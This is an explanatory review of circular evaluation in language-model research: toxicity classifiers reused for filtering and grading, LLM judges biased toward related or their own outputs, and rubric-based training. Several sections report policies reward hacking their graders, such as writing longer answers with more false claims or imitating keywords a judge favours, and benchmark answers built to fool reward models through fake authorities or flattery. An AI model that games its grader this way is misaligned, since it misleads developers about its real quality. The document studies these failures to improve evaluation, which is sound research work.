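Rescoring the continuations but not the prompts can also mislead. Benchmarks usually report separate results for prompts labeled toxic and non-toxic in 2020. Many prompts in the toxic group are harmless by the newer standard and tend to produce harmless continuations, so the models look better than they would if the prompts had been rescored too. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers rescore everything, publish the generated texts, and record the date of scoring. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts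 whenever a new model is added, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control scores have changed.

### How common was circular use?

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 mainly compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. The first author sorted the papers by hand. A language model that repeated the sorting as a check assigned the same category about 80% of the time, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

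Researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets and train models, evaluated those models on benchmarks that Perspective had also labelled, and then used Perspective to grade the outputs. In this loop, toxicity came to mean whatever Perspective scored above a chosen threshold. If the classifier wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, filtering will remove that dialect from the training data. The resulting model will rarely write in it, and Perspective will give the model a lower toxicity score as a result.

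This is a convincing account of how errors can reinforce one another, but the review does not measure how often they did. It put each paper in only one category, so its counts do not show how many teams used Perspective for both filtering and grading. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence. They also say that the errors became invisible at both ends of the loop, but this is true only if nobody looks beyond the scores, and Welbl and colleagues found many of the errors by asking people.

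Perspective also does not seem to have been an unusually bad classifier. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic conditions, though still poorly. They say its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than commercial competitors did about their own classifiers. The problem came from using one classifier for several jobs that should have been independent checks on one another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend, among other things, that no instrument should both label training data and grade the models built from it.

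### After the shutdown

The service will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It will not help users move to a replacement.

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) ran the *RealToxicityPrompts* test with an open classifier because Perspective was not public and might be discontinued. The replacement agreed with Perspective fairly well. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.66, meaning agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. That is close enough to continue the research, but too loose to compare new scores directly with old ones.

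After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore every method with its current version. Earlier versions are already unavailable because users could never choose which version scored their texts. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Between May and August 2026, they also collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*, and they have published these scores. Each score is dated because the service does not reveal a version number.

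Researchers can use the archive to test how closely another classifier matches Perspective on those texts, but not to score a new model's outputs. Someone could train an imitation of Perspective on the archived scores, though it would probably copy the errors too. If the researchers behind an older paper released the generated texts, others can still show them to people or run a different classifier on them, but no one outside the original team can still verify results if only Perspective's scores were published.

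## Does a language-model judge escape the circle?

A general language model might avoid these difficulties. GPT-4, for example, was not fitted to the comparisons behind a particular reward model, so there is no obvious reason for it to overrate the same outputs. If its errors were independent of the training scorer's, its scores would not be inflated.

### GPT-4 and human readers on the same summaries

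Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge DPO's summaries of Reddit posts, and ran a human study to check GPT-4's judgments. They took summaries from DPO, from the supervised model that preference training started from, and from PPO with very random sampling. They compared each with summaries from PPO at its best setting, which always picks the most probable next word.

GPT-4 judged summaries using two prompts. The simple prompt had it choose the summary that better covered the important information in the post. GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that added conciseness as a criterion.

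| Win rate against PPO at its best setting | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

GPT-4's judgments matched people's about as often as people agreed with each other. On DPO's summaries, they matched 67% of the time with the concise prompt and 70% with the simple one, while two people agreed 65% of the time. On the randomly sampled PPO summaries, the same three rates were 85%, 86% and 87%. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for human evaluation.

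The win rates are less reassuring. All six of GPT-4's are lower than the human ones, so it favoured PPO's best summaries more than people did in every comparison. People gave PPO a 14-point lead over the supervised model (57% to 43%), but GPT-4 gave it a 36-point lead even with the concise prompt. A paper that reported only GPT-4's judgments would have more than doubled the apparent benefit of preference training. With the simple prompt, it would also have reported that DPO lost to PPO.

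The agreement rates don't show these errors, which arise because most of the disagreements are in the same direction. If GPT-4 (with the concise prompt) and people judged the same pairs, they disagreed on 21% of those involving the supervised model. Only the people chose the supervised model's summary in 16% of pairs, and only GPT-4 did in 5%. The difference is the 11-point gap in the table, which has a standard error of about four points and so is unlikely to be due to chance. On DPO's summaries, the simple prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the concise one, but its win rate was further from the human win rate because its disagreements were more one-sided.

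Length may be part of the cause. The training comparisons came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward model had overrated long summaries. GPT-4 also overrated them when given the simple prompt, although nobody had fitted it to those comparisons. Two models can therefore share an error without sharing preference data, perhaps just because long answers look thorough.

The team used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges. This was sensible, but it meant they used the same human judgements to choose the prompt and to validate it. With only two prompts to choose from, this can't have inflated GPT-4's measured agreement with people by much. A bigger problem is that the human study covered only summaries, while GPT-4 also judged the paper's dialogue experiment.

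### When the judge wrote the training data

GPT-4 had no part in training those policies. Keeping the judge out of training is harder now that developers use strong language models both to write training examples and to judge the results. This can cause preference leakage, in which a judge favors models trained on examples written by itself or a related model. Li and colleagues measured it when the writer and judge were the same model, when one was derived from the other, and when both belonged to the same model family.

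In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from the pretrained versions because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's outputs. The three models that wrote the answers then served as judges, comparing the fine-tuned models in pairs on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

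The *preference leakage score* measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose student A beats student B 60% of the time under judge A, its teacher, and 40% of the time under judge B. Student A's average win rate is 50%, and its rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, an excess of 20% of the average. If student B likewise wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, its excess is also 20%. The score is the mean of the two excesses, 20%.

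When there are no ties, the definition reduces to

$$\text{score} = \frac{a + b - 1}{4m(1-m)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the win rates that the two students get from their own teachers, and $m$ is student A's average win rate over the two judges. If the students are about equally good, the denominator is close to 1, and the score is simply the number of points by which the judges disagree. In one real case, GPT-4o had its own student winning 55.1% of the time, and Gemini had the same student winning 36.8%. The score was 18.4%, and the choice of judge decided which student won.

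| Teachers, also acting as judges | Score, Mistral students | Score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score alone cannot show which judge is right. In the 60–40 example, people might consider the students equal, and then both judges would be off by 10 points. But if people also preferred student A 60% of the time, judge A would be right and judge B would be off by 20 points, and the score would still be 20%. A score near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have no bias towards their students, or that they have similar tastes and overrate the same answers.

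Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The sample is small, but the order fits the table, where the four highest scores all involve Gemini.

They also collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model more often than the other one, with a gap of 17.8 points between the two error rates. Telling it to be impartial did not help, as the gap was then 18.3 points. This is better evidence of a real bias than the leakage score, because people supplied the right answers. However, the researchers did not report how an unrelated judge did on the same pairs, so some of the 17.8 points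 may come from a preference for these models' style that other judges share.

### What makes the leakage larger or smaller

The bias shrank as the relationship between judge and student became more distant. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the Mistral students they had taught, the average bias score was 23.6%. It was about 20% for students trained on another student's answers instead of the teacher's. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were older, more distantly related models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). The 2.8% may understate the bias of distantly related judges, because older models are weaker judges. A judge that often guesses will give every student a win rate near 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased.

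Li and colleagues also mixed the teacher's answers with human-written examples or with answers from many other models. The score rose steadily with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. A developer who takes only a tenth of the training data from the model that will later act as judge could therefore still get a slightly inflated result.

Small students tended to show more leakage than large ones, but not consistently. Leakage averaged 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter student had the highest score (35.4%), while the two smaller ones were at about 31%. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn features that recur in every example, such as formatting, because they cannot learn much else.

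Other tests support the idea that the bias comes from style. A small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer, compared with 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had almost the same effect. However, the judges do not seem to recognise their students' answers. When asked directly which answers came from a model trained on their outputs, they did about as well as guessing, or worse.

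One variant is close to the circular evaluations described earlier. The students first learned from human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the students were trained on those choices with DPO. The score was only 5.2%, probably because a choice between two answers conveys much less of a model's style than a full answer does. But this was one round of training on fixed labels, so it is weak evidence about a policy that has been optimised for a long time with PPO against the judge's own scores.

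### When a validated judge becomes part of the system

Researchers usually test a language-model judge on systems that don't use it. The results can stop applying once developers build the judge into their systems, as in the retrieval simulation with UMBRELA. Dietz and colleagues encourage developers to re-sort passages by UMBRELA's grades, since people's grades confirmed the benefit. They object only to using UMBRELA again to score the re-sorted lists.

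They measured the damage with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 if they disagree on half. Among the 60 best original systems, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one was 0.84. After re-sorting, it was 0.63, meaning 18% of pairs were in the wrong order. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.44, with 28% of pairs in the wrong order. New methods usually have to show an improvement over systems at that level.

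UMBRELA itself had not changed, and its original validation figure was still 0.84. Every system in the simulation adopted UMBRELA, but in practice only some would, which could make the comparison even less fair.

### Models that judge their own text

A judge can also be biased towards text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this *self-preference* or egocentric bias, and Dietz and colleagues call it "LLM narcissism". They argue that a model tends to give higher scores to text that it assigns a high probability, which includes its own outputs because it generates text by choosing probable words.

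The bias is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. One way to separate bias from quality is to compare the judge's ranking with a human one. GPT-4 placed itself one rank higher on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard than human voters did on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. For three Vicuna models, the average difference was 1.33 ranks. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that leakage to student models can matter more than self-preference, but differences of about one rank across four models are far too little evidence to show that.

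Dietz and colleagues also describe Valence, a company that provides AI coaching at work. Its language-model evaluator rated the coaching as more effective than human assessors did. Valence now uses different models to write and to score, and calibrates the scores on conversations that people have labelled.

Some training methods deliberately make a model its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. They trained it by DPO on the resulting preference pairs, then repeated the process with the improved model. The model's judging can improve along with its answers, but any mistaken preference can also persist from one round to the next. They compared the successive versions using GPT-4 rather than the model's own scores.

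Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested self-grading more thoroughly in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, and a frozen copy of the original model graded each plan using a rubric extracted from a published paper on the same problem. Because only the grader could see the rubric, grading was easier than writing the plan, so even a copy of the same model could provide useful feedback.

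The self-graded score rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the same rubrics began to diverge from it after about step 120, by which time the plans were accumulating unnecessary detail. The researchers chose the checkpoint from step 100 and had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals, assigning three experts to each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. Where all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2.

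The experts' criticisms matched one of the disagreements between the two graders. The frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as decreasingly so. The experts judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36% of the time. Self-grading therefore produced a policy that people preferred overall, but it failed to detect a fault that people noticed.

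For medicine and other sciences, the paper relies on a jury of three models and reports relative gains of 12% to 22%. These gains are weaker evidence than the human result because the jury used the same kind of rubric as the training grader, and one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4, had already helped select the training rubrics and the checkpoint.

### One grader for the rubric and the result

Rubric-based training makes it easy to reuse the training grader for evaluation, because a model that can check criteria during training can also check them on a test set. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), work in this area usually treats the training judge as a fixed implementation detail and most often uses a single model.

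*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helped establish the method. GPT-4o mini scored a Qwen2.5 7B policy's answers against rubrics during training, then graded the finished policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on GPT-4o mini's overall ratings from 1 to 10.

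The evaluation is circular, but two features limit the harm. The physicians' criteria were not the ones used in training, and GPT-4o mini had also trained the comparison policy, so both policies could exploit GPT-4o mini's errors. A policy trained with science rubrics also beat its counterpart by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions whose scoring hardly depends on a judge. This supports the claim that rubrics teach something useful, though it cannot show how much of the 31% a doctor would notice.

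Several of the same Scale AI researchers later examined this kind of grader directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained similar policies with either GPT-4o mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria. Judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria before training. For GPT-OSS-120B, both figures were around 5%.

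Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed below 30% and did not trend upwards. Some of the rise might have happened without exploitation. As a policy stops improving, more of its new credits come from random changes in its answers, and such credits are more likely to be mistakes.

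The HealthBench scores are a clearer sign of harm. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the grader scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. GPT-4o mini's own reward didn't reflect this decline, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. If the policies in the earlier study by Gunjal and colleagues had also passed their peak, the grader's score would not have shown it. That study used different data and settings, so these results don't prove that they had.

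Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without another judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has learned to answer as it would with the rubric in its prompt. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A team can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but because it takes the rubric as given, it would not reveal poor criteria.

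This was a serious problem even with the stronger grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained medical policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is far easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A different grader using the same rubrics would not expose this problem.

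The rubric-free verdict also comes from language models, and the researchers had compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria. People might give the extra completeness more weight than the panel did. But language-model judges err more often by favouring long answers than by favouring short ones, so their preference for the shorter answers here is fairly convincing.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a study at the investment company Vanguard, avoided both problems. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite search queries, with a reward that combined retrieval results and a rubric based on experts' judgements. The rubric's score was bound to rise during training, so they treated it as uninformative. To evaluate the small model, they had another model answer each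 question from the retrieved passages and two judges from other model families rate the answers. The judges saw a reference answer but not the rubric.

With three passages per question, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.743 for a policy trained on retrieval results alone to 0.755 for one also trained with the rubric. The share of questions for which the search found a passage with the answer rose from 71.9% to 74.0%. The gains are small, and the researchers do not report how much results vary between training runs. But both judges rated the rubric-trained policy higher at all three rubric weights tested, and the retrieval result does not depend on either judge's ratings.

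## Does high agreement with people on a benchmark make a classifier a safe judge?

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, and a figure such as 90% sounds like enough. Under the simple noise model used earlier, it would be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate a scorer's accuracy on random pairs to $f$, the fraction of a score gain that is real in that model. They solved their equation numerically, but it simplifies to

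$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

An accuracy of 75% gives $f = 0.5$, as in the earlier worked example, and an accuracy of 90% gives $f = 0.90$. At 90% accuracy, nine-tenths of the reported gain would be real even if the training scorer were also the judge.

High agreement with people on a benchmark is not enough to make a classifier a safe judge. Published agreement figures depend heavily on which outputs the researchers compare, and a judge's errors on optimised outputs can be quite different from its errors on ordinary ones.

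### Three ways to measure agreement

Testing a judge against human judgements is called *meta-evaluation*. The most common measure is accuracy on chosen-rejected pairs. People mark one of two answers as better, and the judge is right if it gives that answer the higher score. A second measure is the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings of single outputs. For the third, researchers rank systems by the judge's average score for their outputs and compare this ranking with a human one. Gehrmann points out that a judge's performance on single outputs does not always match its performance on whole systems.

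For example, suppose people prefer system A to B on 70% of prompts, B to C on 70%, and A to C on 80%. A poor judge reverses 40% of these verdicts at random. It then prefers A to B on 54% of prompts ($0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4$), B to C on 54%, and A to C on 56%. Given a few thousand prompts, the judge and the people will both rank the systems in the order A, B, C. The rank correlation is 1, although the judge agrees with people on only 60% of single comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

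A judge can agree with people on most prompts and still pick the wrong model. If people prefer A to B on 52% of prompts and the judge agrees with them on 90%, the other 10% could all be prompts where people prefer A and the judge prefers B. The judge would then put A's win rate at 42%, and B would appear to be better. With 90% agreement, the judge's estimate of the win rate can be off by as much as ten points in either direction.

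*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 scorers, including prompted language models, on 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chat models. Users of Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, had voted on each pair. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, but its ranking of the 20 models correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking. A crude baseline that favours longer answers was more accurate (59.8%), but its ranking correlated at only 0.34.

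The same data show how one-sided the errors can be. With one standard prompt, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes overall, but only 52.7% where people had preferred the shorter answer. Some drop is expected, because longer answers are often better and a sensible judge will sometimes be wrong about the exceptions. But these errors all favor the longer answer, so a policy that learns to write at length will benefit from them.

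### What does a figure of 90% depend on?

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, consists of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, tried to include pairs with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in one of two programs. They tested more than 80 models. The best averaged 89.0 overall, with 96.9% on ordinary chat, 76.8% on chat questions meant to be tricky, and 74.3% on older sets of human preferences. Some of the ordinary chat pairs compared an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model.

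Accuracy at predicting human votes is low partly because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time. A judge can reach 90% only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, or where something other than taste determines the correct answer.

Recent judges show the same gap. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly on 92.0% of pairs from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, but on only 62.7% of pairs from Frick and colleagues' human votes. GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 92.6% and 64.7%.

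The higher figures also only partly measure agreement with people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used several methods to label its 1,865 prompts. For instance, programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and the researchers verified the mathematics by hand. For factual accuracy, which accounts for a quarter of the prompts, they kept a label if two language models agreed on it, and spot-checked the results. A language-model judge can score well on that part by making the same mistakes as those two models.

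About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas the first RewardBench reused prompts from existing tests. The new version also adds sections on factual accuracy, precise instructions and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Most importantly, the scorer usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

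Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, but much of this drop could come from the format, which requires picking the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A scorer that gets 90% of pairs right would pick the best of four 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent ($0.9^3$), and somewhat more often if they were not. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' test and 90.1% when Lai and colleagues tested it on pairs, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

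Developers may also have tuned their models to the original benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were more closely related for a range of reward models they trained themselves than for other developers' models, which they took as a possible sign of such tuning.

A good general score does not show which judge is best for a particular task, as two small experiments by Gehrmann show. The first used CometKiwi, the 550-million-parameter translation metric that beat GPT-4o on translations into Chinese. On hard translations into German, CometKiwi was right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for Aya Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter language model, and 61% for GPT-4o. On translations into English, CometKiwi scored only 59% from either language, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. GPT-4o had the higher average over all four directions, 72% to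 68%, but a team that translates out of English might still do better with CometKiwi.

In the second experiment, Gehrmann gave language models the same instructions as human annotators and asked whether each of 7,793 summaries was supported by its source article. The best prompted model's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated model trained on annotations from the same dataset. That training gave the dedicated model an advantage, and may have taught it some of the annotators' quirks as well as the task.

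The prompted models matched the human labels up to 74% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. By the usual standard, the best models were as good as people, even though a better judge was available. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the summaries, which suggests that they relied on similar features and made many of the same mistakes.

### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

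Several teams have trained policies against different reward models to test whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well the policy turns out. Testing a reward model this way is not quite the same as testing it as a judge, because it could improve a policy and still exaggerate the improvement. But if training against an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy while the reward score rises, then accuracy does not make that model a safe judge of the policy.

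A classifier's accuracy on a benchmark is a good guide to how well it works under light optimisation. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, most of which had checkable answers. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results. However, best-of-16 moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats, and reinforcement learning usually moves it much further.

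When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, the relationship between benchmark score and policy quality mostly disappeared. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. These had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

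Unusually, Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a randomly selected lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of pairs with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days. The Arena score summarises these votes using the Bradley-Terry formula. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 before this training.

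| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
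| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though the differences are within the margin of error. Accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor of the Arena score, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its benchmark. The ability to rank whole systems barely predicted the score. Skywork Gemma ranked the 20 chat models better than any of the other eight reward models, but its policy was among the worst. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked only models that did well on it.

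A correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also examined many combinations of measures and topics, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true one. They found a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest topics instead of using its average. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. That is plausible, but one round of DPO on fixed pairs gives a policy little opportunity to search for weaknesses.

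LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, suggests using accuracy to choose a scorer for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing models. This advice is reasonable if the judge had no part in training the models. The 20 chat models that Skywork Gemma ranked so well came from many developers, who had not all optimised them against the same scorer.

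Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled test by using simulations instead of human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true scorer and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained a policy on the stand-in and measured its improvement as a share of the improvement available from training on the true scorer.

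The rank correlation between a stand-in's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh. More importantly, they found that stand-ins with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. With one reward model as the truth, quality hardly fell as best-of-$n$ selection became stronger, but with another, it fell for nearly every stand-in, which the noise model behind the formula above cannot produce. All ten reward models started from the same language model, so accuracy may predict even less when the truth is human opinion.

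Lai and colleagues found a starker example with two judges that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% vs. 74.7%, 87.9% vs. 88.5%, and 65.2% vs. 65.1%). They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. But on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

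They explain this by saying that RRM-32B often chose the right reply for the wrong reason. For example, it might choose the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but justify the choice by citing the reply's bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's explanations for correct choices missed the real reason, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of writing kinder replies.

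This account fits the collapse, but it is based on a comparison of only two judges, and a judge's written explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. The measurement is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest mismatches of all the models tested.

### The outputs that nobody tested

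All of these benchmarks measure agreement on outputs that nobody had optimised against the judge being tested. When outputs have been optimised against the judge, as in a circular evaluation, an error too rare to affect the benchmark can dominate the results.

Suppose one in 200 of a model's answers contains an invented citation, and the judge gives these answers its highest scores. Only about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the judge will pick an answer with an invented citation 8% of the time in best-of-16 sampling, 39% in best-of-100 and 99% in best-of-1,000. A policy that invents a citation every time can have a KL divergence from the original model of only $\log 200$, or 5.3 nats, far below that of the successful summarisation policies of 2020.

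*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that found a flaw of this kind by itself. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the optimiser raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the wording instead of making the output more precise. Nothing in the record of earlier changes had pointed to the keywords. The developers had also adjusted a judge to fit ten labelled cases, which improved its agreement on those cases but not its agreement with human judgement in general.

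Wen and colleagues tried building the benchmark from answers by the model they were about to optimise, but this did not consistently improve their predictions. The quality of the answers mattered more than whether they came from that model. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs where the better answer came from near the top of the true ranking and the worse one from the middle, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards high-ranking answers. Wolf and colleagues similarly warn that comparing average scores on a held-out set misses differences among the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most in optimisation.

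### Testing the judge on optimised outputs

To close the gap, researchers would have to show people pairs of outputs from the finished policy and a baseline, without revealing which is which, and have the judge assess the same pairs. The most important check is whether the judge's win rate matches the human one. The agreement rate can hide one-sided errors, but a drop in it can still be a warning sign. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, agreed with labellers less often on a tuned policy's summaries. Repeating the comparison at several strengths of optimisation would show where the judge starts to fail.

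Some benchmarks from 2026 partly test whether a classifier can be fooled. *RewardHackBench*, introduced in *HARVE* (2026), pairs 1,203 good answers with flawed ones designed to fool a reward model. The flawed answers cite fake authorities, flatter the user, answer a slightly different question, or hide errors behind polished prose. Two New York lawyers helped write the legal questions and good answers. The benchmark is a useful test of known tricks, but a policy may find a new one during training.

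Another approach is to compare a benchmark's ranking of reward models with the performance of the policies they produce. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-$n$ results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two earlier datasets had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14, so the new benchmark is an improvement, but it is still a poor basis for choosing a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes a version of accuracy that gives more weight to the mistakes most likely to harm a policy during training. This version usually predicted the trained policies' performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

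*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small test that is close to the right one. People and four language-model judges blindly compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the model it started from. By majority vote, the judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. People preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

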